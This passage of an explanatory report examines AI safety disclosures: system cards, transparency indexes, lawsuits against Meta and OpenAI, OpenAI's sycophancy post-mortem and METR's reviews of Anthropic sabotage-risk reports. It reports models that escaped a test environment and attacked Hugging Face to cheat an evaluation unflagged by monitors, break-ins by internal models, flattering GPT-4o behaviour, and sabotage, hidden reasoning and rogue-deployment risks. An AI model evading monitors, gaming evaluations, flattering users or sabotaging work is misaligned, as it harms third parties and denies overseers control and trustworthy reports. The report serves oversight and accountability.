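GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar refusal results, but o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. A reader who saw only one of the two measures would miss one of these differences. The experiment is a demonstration, not a proper safety assessment. The models are old, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the harmless questions are only a stand-in for harmful ones.

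### What the same companies published in 2026

xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has improved the most. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation in April, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* later ran to 41 pages. It reports hacking and biology tests without safeguards and refusals with them, much as Bowen and colleagues had asked. It also includes some results that got worse. Compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, for example, rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9%. A company that was picking only flattering results would have left that out.

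The card's reporting of thresholds is still weak. It states that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but it does not print those thresholds next to the scores. They come from a framework that xAI (2026) published in June. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology. Human experts score 22.1%, according to the Grok 4 card, so readers would want to know the threshold.

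The dishonesty rate has fallen to 1.9%, but xAI also changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. Although that change seems sensible, it means nobody can compare the new figure with the old rates of 43% and 71.9%, or with the old limit of 50%.

The card says that unnamed "third-party evaluators" confirmed the results on hacking, and it thanks 14 partners without specifying which of them, if any, did this work. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the next model, released on 21 September, set a record on HackerBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful hacking requests. HackerBench is the company's internal test. Grok 4.6 had already complied with only 6.9% of its harmful or dual-use requests, compared with between 23% and 36% for other companies' models. A buyer cannot check whether the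 safeguards are really that good or the questions happen to suit them.

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. xAI lists both among its sources for rival models' scores on hacking tests run without safeguards, so competitors evidently find such cards useful.

Google's record is harder to judge from its own list. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from 13 October. But each card has a single date, which may be when Google published the card or last changed it. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, and the list doesn't show that the model had been available since March. To know whether a report was ready on launch day, a reader therefore has to save a copy that day.

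xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now says that the company publishes a detailed card for each of its "frontier models". That is welcome, but the promise has the same loophole that OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, since the company decides which models are frontier models. New laws are starting to replace some of these promises with duties.

### What transparency indexes measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, probably the best-known systematic comparison of companies' disclosures, gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies that disclose little. IBM scored 95, and xAI shared last place with 14.

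Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores the company on what it discloses. xAI got zero on the question of how users learn that it trains its models on their data, although the assessors quote a passage from its terms about what users type in. A sample answer to another question only names two sources of user data, a chatbot and a social media platform. A company could earn the point with such an answer whether or not it used the data responsibly.

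The index therefore measures disclosure, not safety. Under it, xAI would deserve credit for publishing the 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, and in a sense it does, because nobody could have spotted the broken rule otherwise. But a higher transparency score is not a sign of a safer model. The index also gives trivial and vital facts equal weight, so a company can raise its score considerably without revealing the result buyers most need.

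The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, tries to judge safety practices more directly. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades, and in December 2025 no company scored above a C+. The experts still depend heavily on what companies publish or tell them, so a careful but secretive company would get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, which companies with bad grades will probably point out.

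### Models that only the company uses

A model card normally accompanies a public release, so a model kept inside the company may never get one. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also thinks the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies have actually used the model.

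Chan spoke after a series of break-ins by AI models. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems while running without the monitoring used on public versions.

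It is reasonable to switch off safeguards for a test, as Bowen and colleagues recommend, because a model that refuses to hack anything reveals little about how well it can hack. But the test environment then has to contain the model, and in these cases it did not. A bank that reads a system card learns how often the public version refuses to attack a computer. The internal versions, however, attacked systems belonging to people who were not customers for those models and could not have learned of the danger from any system card.

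xAI's policy of August 2025 does touch on internal use. It says the company may publish figures such as the share of its code that its models write. That would show how much xAI depends on its models, but not whether they are safe to use in this way.

The break-ins showed that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may not get one. If developers kept their strongest models internal, the public could have less information about the most dangerous models than about any others.

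## Meta and OpenAI chatbots: internal test results that became public

Outsiders rarely learn how an unreleased model performed in its developer's own tests. One exception came in February 2026, when a witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed the court the company's test results for a chatbot. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT and explained why its tests had not stopped the release. In both cases, outsiders can partly compare what the company knew privately with what it did.

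### Meta's chatbot tests in the New Mexico trial

The results, dated 6 June 2025, came from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system break its rules. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that the chatbot failed about 67% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 64% of those on sexual crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 55% of those on suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, presented the figures on the state's behalf and said he would not want anyone under 18 to have such conversations. Meta replied that it had withheld the product because of the concerns its testers had raised.

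Red teams choose prompts that are likely to produce failures, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations would have failed. But teenagers can try more than once, and at a failure rate of 67%, three independent attempts would produce at least one failure 96% of the time.

Meta held its chatbot back, whereas Evolv kept selling a scanner that it knew missed knives. If Meta's account is right, it acted on its private test results, but the only evidence for that reason is Meta's own statement. A parent would also want to know whether Meta later released a revised version and how it did in the same tests.

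The chatbot was a small part of a case about Facebook and Instagram that New Mexico filed in 2023. State investigators had created accounts posing as children, and the lawsuit says these accounts received sexual material and requests for more, according to ABC17 News. This was a kind of external validation, and the state could compare its results with Meta's own records. Newsday describes thousands of pages of documents at the trial, including internal reports on child safety.

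Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Like the vague but truthful label on Grossman's box of apples, such a warning is true whether safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts or two times in three, so parents learn very little from it.

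On 24 March 2026 the jury sided with the state, finding that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The penalty was $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work, as KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports. The total is now $942 million. These decisions concern social media, not the chatbot. They are separate from the $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, which PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported in October.

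### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Meta's testers found the problem they were looking for, but OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not check for sycophancy, the term researchers use for a model's tendency to please the user. On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

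By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company described what it had known before the release:

| Check | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
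| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from other tests. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

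The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test. Publishing the full trial results would therefore have made the update look better, and repeating the trial would probably have produced the same misleading result.

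OpenAI's separate safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had also tested many of the training changes one at a time. Its early assessment was that changes that looked beneficial individually had together weakened the reward that limited sycophancy.

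Customers had little chance of spotting this in advance. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. A business that tested ChatGPT in early April would have had a different model under the same name by the end of the month.

The post-mortem is unusually frank, but it contains no scores and does not give the number of testers who had doubts. That number matters because overruling two uneasy testers out of 50 is very different from overruling half of them. Readers would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine.

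OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to describe the known limitations of smaller updates.

### What the lawsuits allege about OpenAI's testing

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI knowingly cut its safety tests short. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

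Most of the detail concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the withdrawn update. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a single week. It also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. It quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." According to the complaint, the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the testing had been "squeezed".

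Florida also alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that the board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. If this is true, even the board could not rely on a summary of the company's safety reviews.

Florida's account of the testing comes from press reports and former employees, not from OpenAI's test records. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but has not proved.

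Florida's complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence against the model that several people used before they came to harm. OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, which was available for only a few days. One of the people Florida names, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died before that update came out. Earlier versions may have been sycophantic too, and OpenAI says it had been discussing that risk for some time, but its admission does not establish how those versions behaved.

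On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI made unfounded safety claims while rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. The states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

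OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune adds that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer.

The number of lawsuits makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. A private suit from June, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the allegation about a single week of testing and quotes the same employee as Florida's complaint. The ten complaints draw on the same few former employees, so they don't independently confirm one another. OpenAI's own test schedules and results would be much better evidence, and the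 lawsuits may eventually make them public.

### How internal results come out

Meta's chatbot results became public through the New Mexico lawsuit. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A court can keep much of this material confidential, so the public mostly sees what lawyers choose to use in open court to help their side. Discovery can still reach well beyond the original dispute. For example, New Mexico sued over social media about a year and a half before Meta recorded its chatbot results.

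Whistleblowers can reveal things that no test report contains, such as a manager overruling the testers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in New Mexico about his attempts to warn executives after his daughter received sexual solicitations on Instagram. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) names him and McCoy, a co-director of the centre, as key witnesses. But a former employee may misremember events, know only part of the story or hold a grudge. Current employees risk their jobs by speaking out, although some state laws now protect those who report serious dangers.

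A company post-mortem can appear much sooner than evidence in court. OpenAI published its longer account eight days after the rollout began, while Meta's chatbot results took eight months to reach a courtroom. But the company decides what goes into a post-mortem and has much less reason to write one about a failure that nobody outside has noticed.

All of these routes favour disputes and failures, so the results that become public cannot show how common bad results are. Suppose companies run 1,000 internal evaluations and 100 of them reveal a serious problem. If 10% of the bad results become public but only 1% of the good ones do, outsiders will see ten bad results and nine good ones, so more than half will be bad, although the true share is 10%.

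The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases, because people do not sue over harms they have not noticed, and discovery cannot uncover results from tests a company never ran. A careless company with few records may therefore look better in court than a careful one that wrote everything down.

### Whether exposure discourages testing

One objection to using internal results in court is that companies may test less or write less down if the frank reports they commission can become evidence against them. Meta could fairly complain that its red team did its job and that the state then used the results against it.

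The strength of this incentive depends on what the company does with a bad result. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would cost the company $50 million in claims if it released the product unfixed. A company that would fix the fault saves $10 million on average by testing. If the record of a bad result has a 10% chance of surfacing in another lawsuit and costing $30 million, testing also adds an average cost of $0.6 million, so the company should still test. A company that would release the product whatever the result gains nothing from the test, and the record could show that it knew about the danger. Exposure is therefore most likely to discourage testing at companies that would have ignored the results.

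Skipping tests also carries legal risks. Florida lists offering a product "without adequate safety testing" among OpenAI's allegedly unfair practices, and the eight states also complain of too little testing. Meta ran its chatbot tests and recorded the failure rates while New Mexico was already suing it, which is some further evidence against the objection, though one case doesn't show how many tests companies avoided.

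The worry about written records is more convincing, because a company can test a product and discuss the results only in meetings. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality, and that the restrictions had tightened after an earlier leak of internal studies. Meta denied suppressing research. Florida's complaint contains a possible example at OpenAI, although it did not involve a safety test. After the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023, an outside inquiry examined his conduct, and people close to it reportedly said nobody wrote a report. The complaint does not establish that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

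States can also use a company's public admissions against it. Florida did so with OpenAI's statement about sycophancy, and the eight states cite its admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made those later admissions after Florida had sued, so the lawsuit did not stop all disclosure, but OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another company secret. A better test of the lawsuit's effect would be whether companies still publish faults that only their own staff have seen.

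## METR's reviews of confidential evidence from AI companies

Lawsuits and whistleblowers usually reveal internal results only after something has gone wrong. A company can also show its unpublished evidence to an outside organisation and let it publish an opinion. METR has written such reviews since October 2025, most of them about Anthropic. It sees far more than the public does, but the companies decide what to show it and, to varying degrees, what it may disclose.

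### The pilot review of October 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might spoil safety research or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its main reasons are that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

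METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the outside check worked. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the report, with the planned redactions and the text that would replace them. The team also received samples from earlier tests and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and had permission to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. The report and the review went through several revisions before publication on 28 October.

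METR's review was closer to an audit than a replication because it mainly examined Anthropic's argument and the evidence behind it. METR's own measurements of how well the models handled long software tasks came from earlier work.

### The assurance checklist

A reviewer can read every document it receives and still miss a fact that nobody mentioned. To reduce this risk, METR uses an assurance checklist of assumptions, each of which the developer must confirm or decline to confirm, with a short explanation. METR introduced the checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

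Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- training had not quietly weakened the abilities METR was trying to judge
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any point in its training
- METR had enough access to get about the same performance from the model as Anthropic could
- Anthropic knew nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

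The last item is close to the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom's seller could prove but most AI vendors cannot. A checklist doesn't prove it, but a company that hides a relevant fact now has to give a false answer in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

METR published the checklist questions but not Anthropic's answers. It did not say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed, so readers know only that Anthropic completed the checklist.

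To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew enough to spot a false answer, METR would have an 80% chance of missing it with one interview and an 11% chance with ten.

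METR learned more by asking for details on five points:

| METR's question | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| How accurate were the systems that monitored the model? | Anthropic shared evidence. METR considered running its own test but expected to learn little from it. |
| What had Anthropic done about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model? | Anthropic shared evidence. |
| How much had the computing behind the models grown from one to the next? | Anthropic explained its method and later added details. METR could not directly verify the estimates. |
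| Had training put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers? | Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. It then looked again and found that this might not be true. |
| Had any employee blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it? | Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy relating to sabotage. |

The answer about training pressure shows most clearly what METR's questions could achieve. Developers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful, but a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic's first answer was probably an honest mistake, since the company found and reported the contrary evidence itself. It revised parts of its report after the second look. A checklist can discourage developers from lying, but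 it can't ensure that they know what happened during training.

Several of METR's other conclusions depended on Anthropic's good faith. METR could not confirm the computing estimates, and it had only the company's word that nobody had reported a breach. Anthropic also supplied the monitoring evidence and had searched its own records for worrying incidents. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting such incidents and share them with reviewers, because finding no incidents means little without a thorough search.

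### Redactions and disagreements in the pilot

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as the argument. METR judged them by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of material it was
- whether the stated reasons were sound
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

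The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was complete. METR also accepted Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.

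Two redactions were material to METR's assessment. The first concealed an estimate of how much the "effective compute" behind Opus 4 had grown, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. This estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The second concealed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed before it could agree that the report's conclusion applied to both. METR persuaded Anthropic to say publicly that it had shared this information, though the information stayed secret. For the effective compute estimate, readers have to trust both Anthropic's calculation and METR's judgement.

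METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it had three significant disagreements with the report. It thought Opus 4 could pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing about them. It also thought the model might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how complicated it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. METR did not think any of this changed the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had caused no such trouble, but those reasons become weaker as models become more capable.

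An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues (17 minor and 6 significant), and the published version lists 12 (9 minor and 3 significant). Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues had been dropped. Anthropic had settled some of those by explaining things to METR privately rather than by correcting the report. The revisions improved the risk report, but they also removed evidence of how good Anthropic's first attempt had been. A relying party would want that evidence, because most internal safety reports never get an outside reviewer.

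A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to check METR's review before publication. Anthropic made no changes, but METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would use this check to protect secrets and not to approve conclusions.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

METR solved the problem of the vanishing issues in its next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published two documents titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first assesses the draft that Anthropic shared on 11 February, and the second assesses the revised draft of 3 March. An appendix lists what METR dropped between the two, including two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended reading the first version, which shows how the report looked before METR's criticism improved it.

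Anthropic labelled four of the sabotage report's five redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label on the fifth, and it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Only someone who had read the redacted text could raise these minor objections.

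Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers never appeared in its report. For example, it told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each thing it disclosed privately. Its judgement on the redactions therefore covered only passages that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed.

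This time Anthropic had a general right to veto the review. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It also said that in future reviews it wanted companies to be able to redact secrets but not to veto a whole review.

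METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR added that it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable to consider that record in March, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

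The May review was harsher. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field, supported it.

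Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still finds the support inadequate after taking the expected changes into account. A buyer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of this. The agreement was good evidence that the model was safe in this respect, but it did little to show that Anthropic's own reports were reliable.

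### Two reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different access for each.

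Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

The review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". METR had agreed to the work earlier, on the old terms, so the review did not draw on that access, though a reader could easily have assumed that it did.

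The second review, published on 5 November, did draw on confidential evidence. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

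METR had both the public and private versions of the August report, so it could also compare them. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

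The public wording accurately described the central estimate, and Anthropic's view that this estimate was probably too high gives the wording some further support. But it left readers with a less accurate picture than Anthropic had. Readers could not have detected the difference from public documents, and learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions and was free to describe it.

METR's reviews do not cover the whole risk report. The Next Web argues that the report's most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic reported that its filters against such misuse had not been running on a large volume of contractors' conversations. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, contains no review of that section. Readers who took METR's reviews as approval of the whole report would therefore have been mistaken.

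### When the best evidence stays secret

Alongside its November review, METR published a longer study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the 2025 pilot, only two redactions had mattered. METR now had far more access than in the pilot, but readers could check a smaller share of the evidence behind its conclusions.

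Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

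Readers can still check part of the main result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. As Bot Mutiny explains, the published benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's final range is about as wide as the range of these published figures, so the confidential evidence does not seem to have narrowed the estimate much. Outsiders probably have much less evidence for checking METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

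AP (2026) reported, without these qualifications, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than one about well-specified tasks.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than most for withholding results, because details of how a company improves its models faster could help competitors do the same, which would add to the danger METR was investigating. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Having more readers is most useful for evidence like this, because other experts might interpret it differently.

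In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more generally to this way of working. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage, without settled methods or standard claims that an outsider could verify. Readers can accept a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because accounting has agreed rules for reading them. An opinion on the risk from AI depends far more on who gives it. Cotra therefore doubts that anyone can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays confidential and outsiders see only experts' judgements.

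A reader who thinks METR is competent and honest should give its opinion considerable weight even though the evidence is confidential, and METR disclosed some facts that could count against it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The only compensation METR took from Anthropic was free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

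### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly could start a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), however, they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

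Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. This access addressed the gap that system cards leave when a company doesn't release a model. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use. The final, public report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

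Companies could have non-public facts about themselves redacted or anonymized, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made clear that this was notice, not a request for permission. METR did make minor edits for accuracy and add some information the companies supplied.

The arrangement gave METR much more control than it had over its reviews of Anthropic's reports at the time, but it has not become the norm for all of METR's work. According to METR (2026), Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, as it could with Mythos 5.2. Because the terms vary between reviews and between companies, readers have to check them each time. METR's later work inside OpenAI led to a separate dispute.

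METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help to a buyer choosing between them.

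Most careful researchers would leave out a claim they could not defend and did not need. But METR may have been stricter about unflattering claims than flattering ones, and outsiders cannot measure any difference. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR meets the financial condition, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The operational condition is harder to meet because METR needs access from the companies.

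### What the redaction statement does and does not cover

At the top of the Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers of an ordinary redacted document should suspect that the missing parts contain the worst news, as with Evolv's public report on its scanner. But METR had seen the missing parts here, so if it is honest, readers can rule out the possibility that it saw a decisive fact and quietly agreed to hide it.

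The statement covers only redactions of information that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which METR described as a subjective judgement. Companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, which the report does not list individually.

Even a small chance of error on each redaction adds up over many redactions. Suppose companies made 20 redactions that METR considered unimportant, and there was a 5% chance that another expert would have disagreed about each one. The chance that at least one disputed redaction went unmentioned would be 64%. METR's judgement may well be better than that, but readers can't estimate its error rate without seeing some of the redacted passages.

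The statement also applies only to conclusions about rogue deployments. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) notes that the report leaves out the danger of AI undermining human control indirectly. A redacted fact could matter greatly to someone worried about that danger, or about biological weapons, without affecting METR's conclusions.

Most importantly, a company can only redact what it has first disclosed. The redaction statement would still be true if an employee had never told METR about a failed test. METR reduced this risk by working with the models directly, so it did not get all its evidence from the companies. It could not check facts about the companies' internal affairs this way, such as incidents that staff had chosen not to mention. A relying party should therefore read the redaction statement together with METR's description of its access, and give the statement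 less weight where METR had to depend on what employees told it.

### The option to leave silently

Each company could withdraw from the pilot without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of any non-public information. By then, the company could have read METR's private report about it. The public report therefore covers the four companies that chose to stay.

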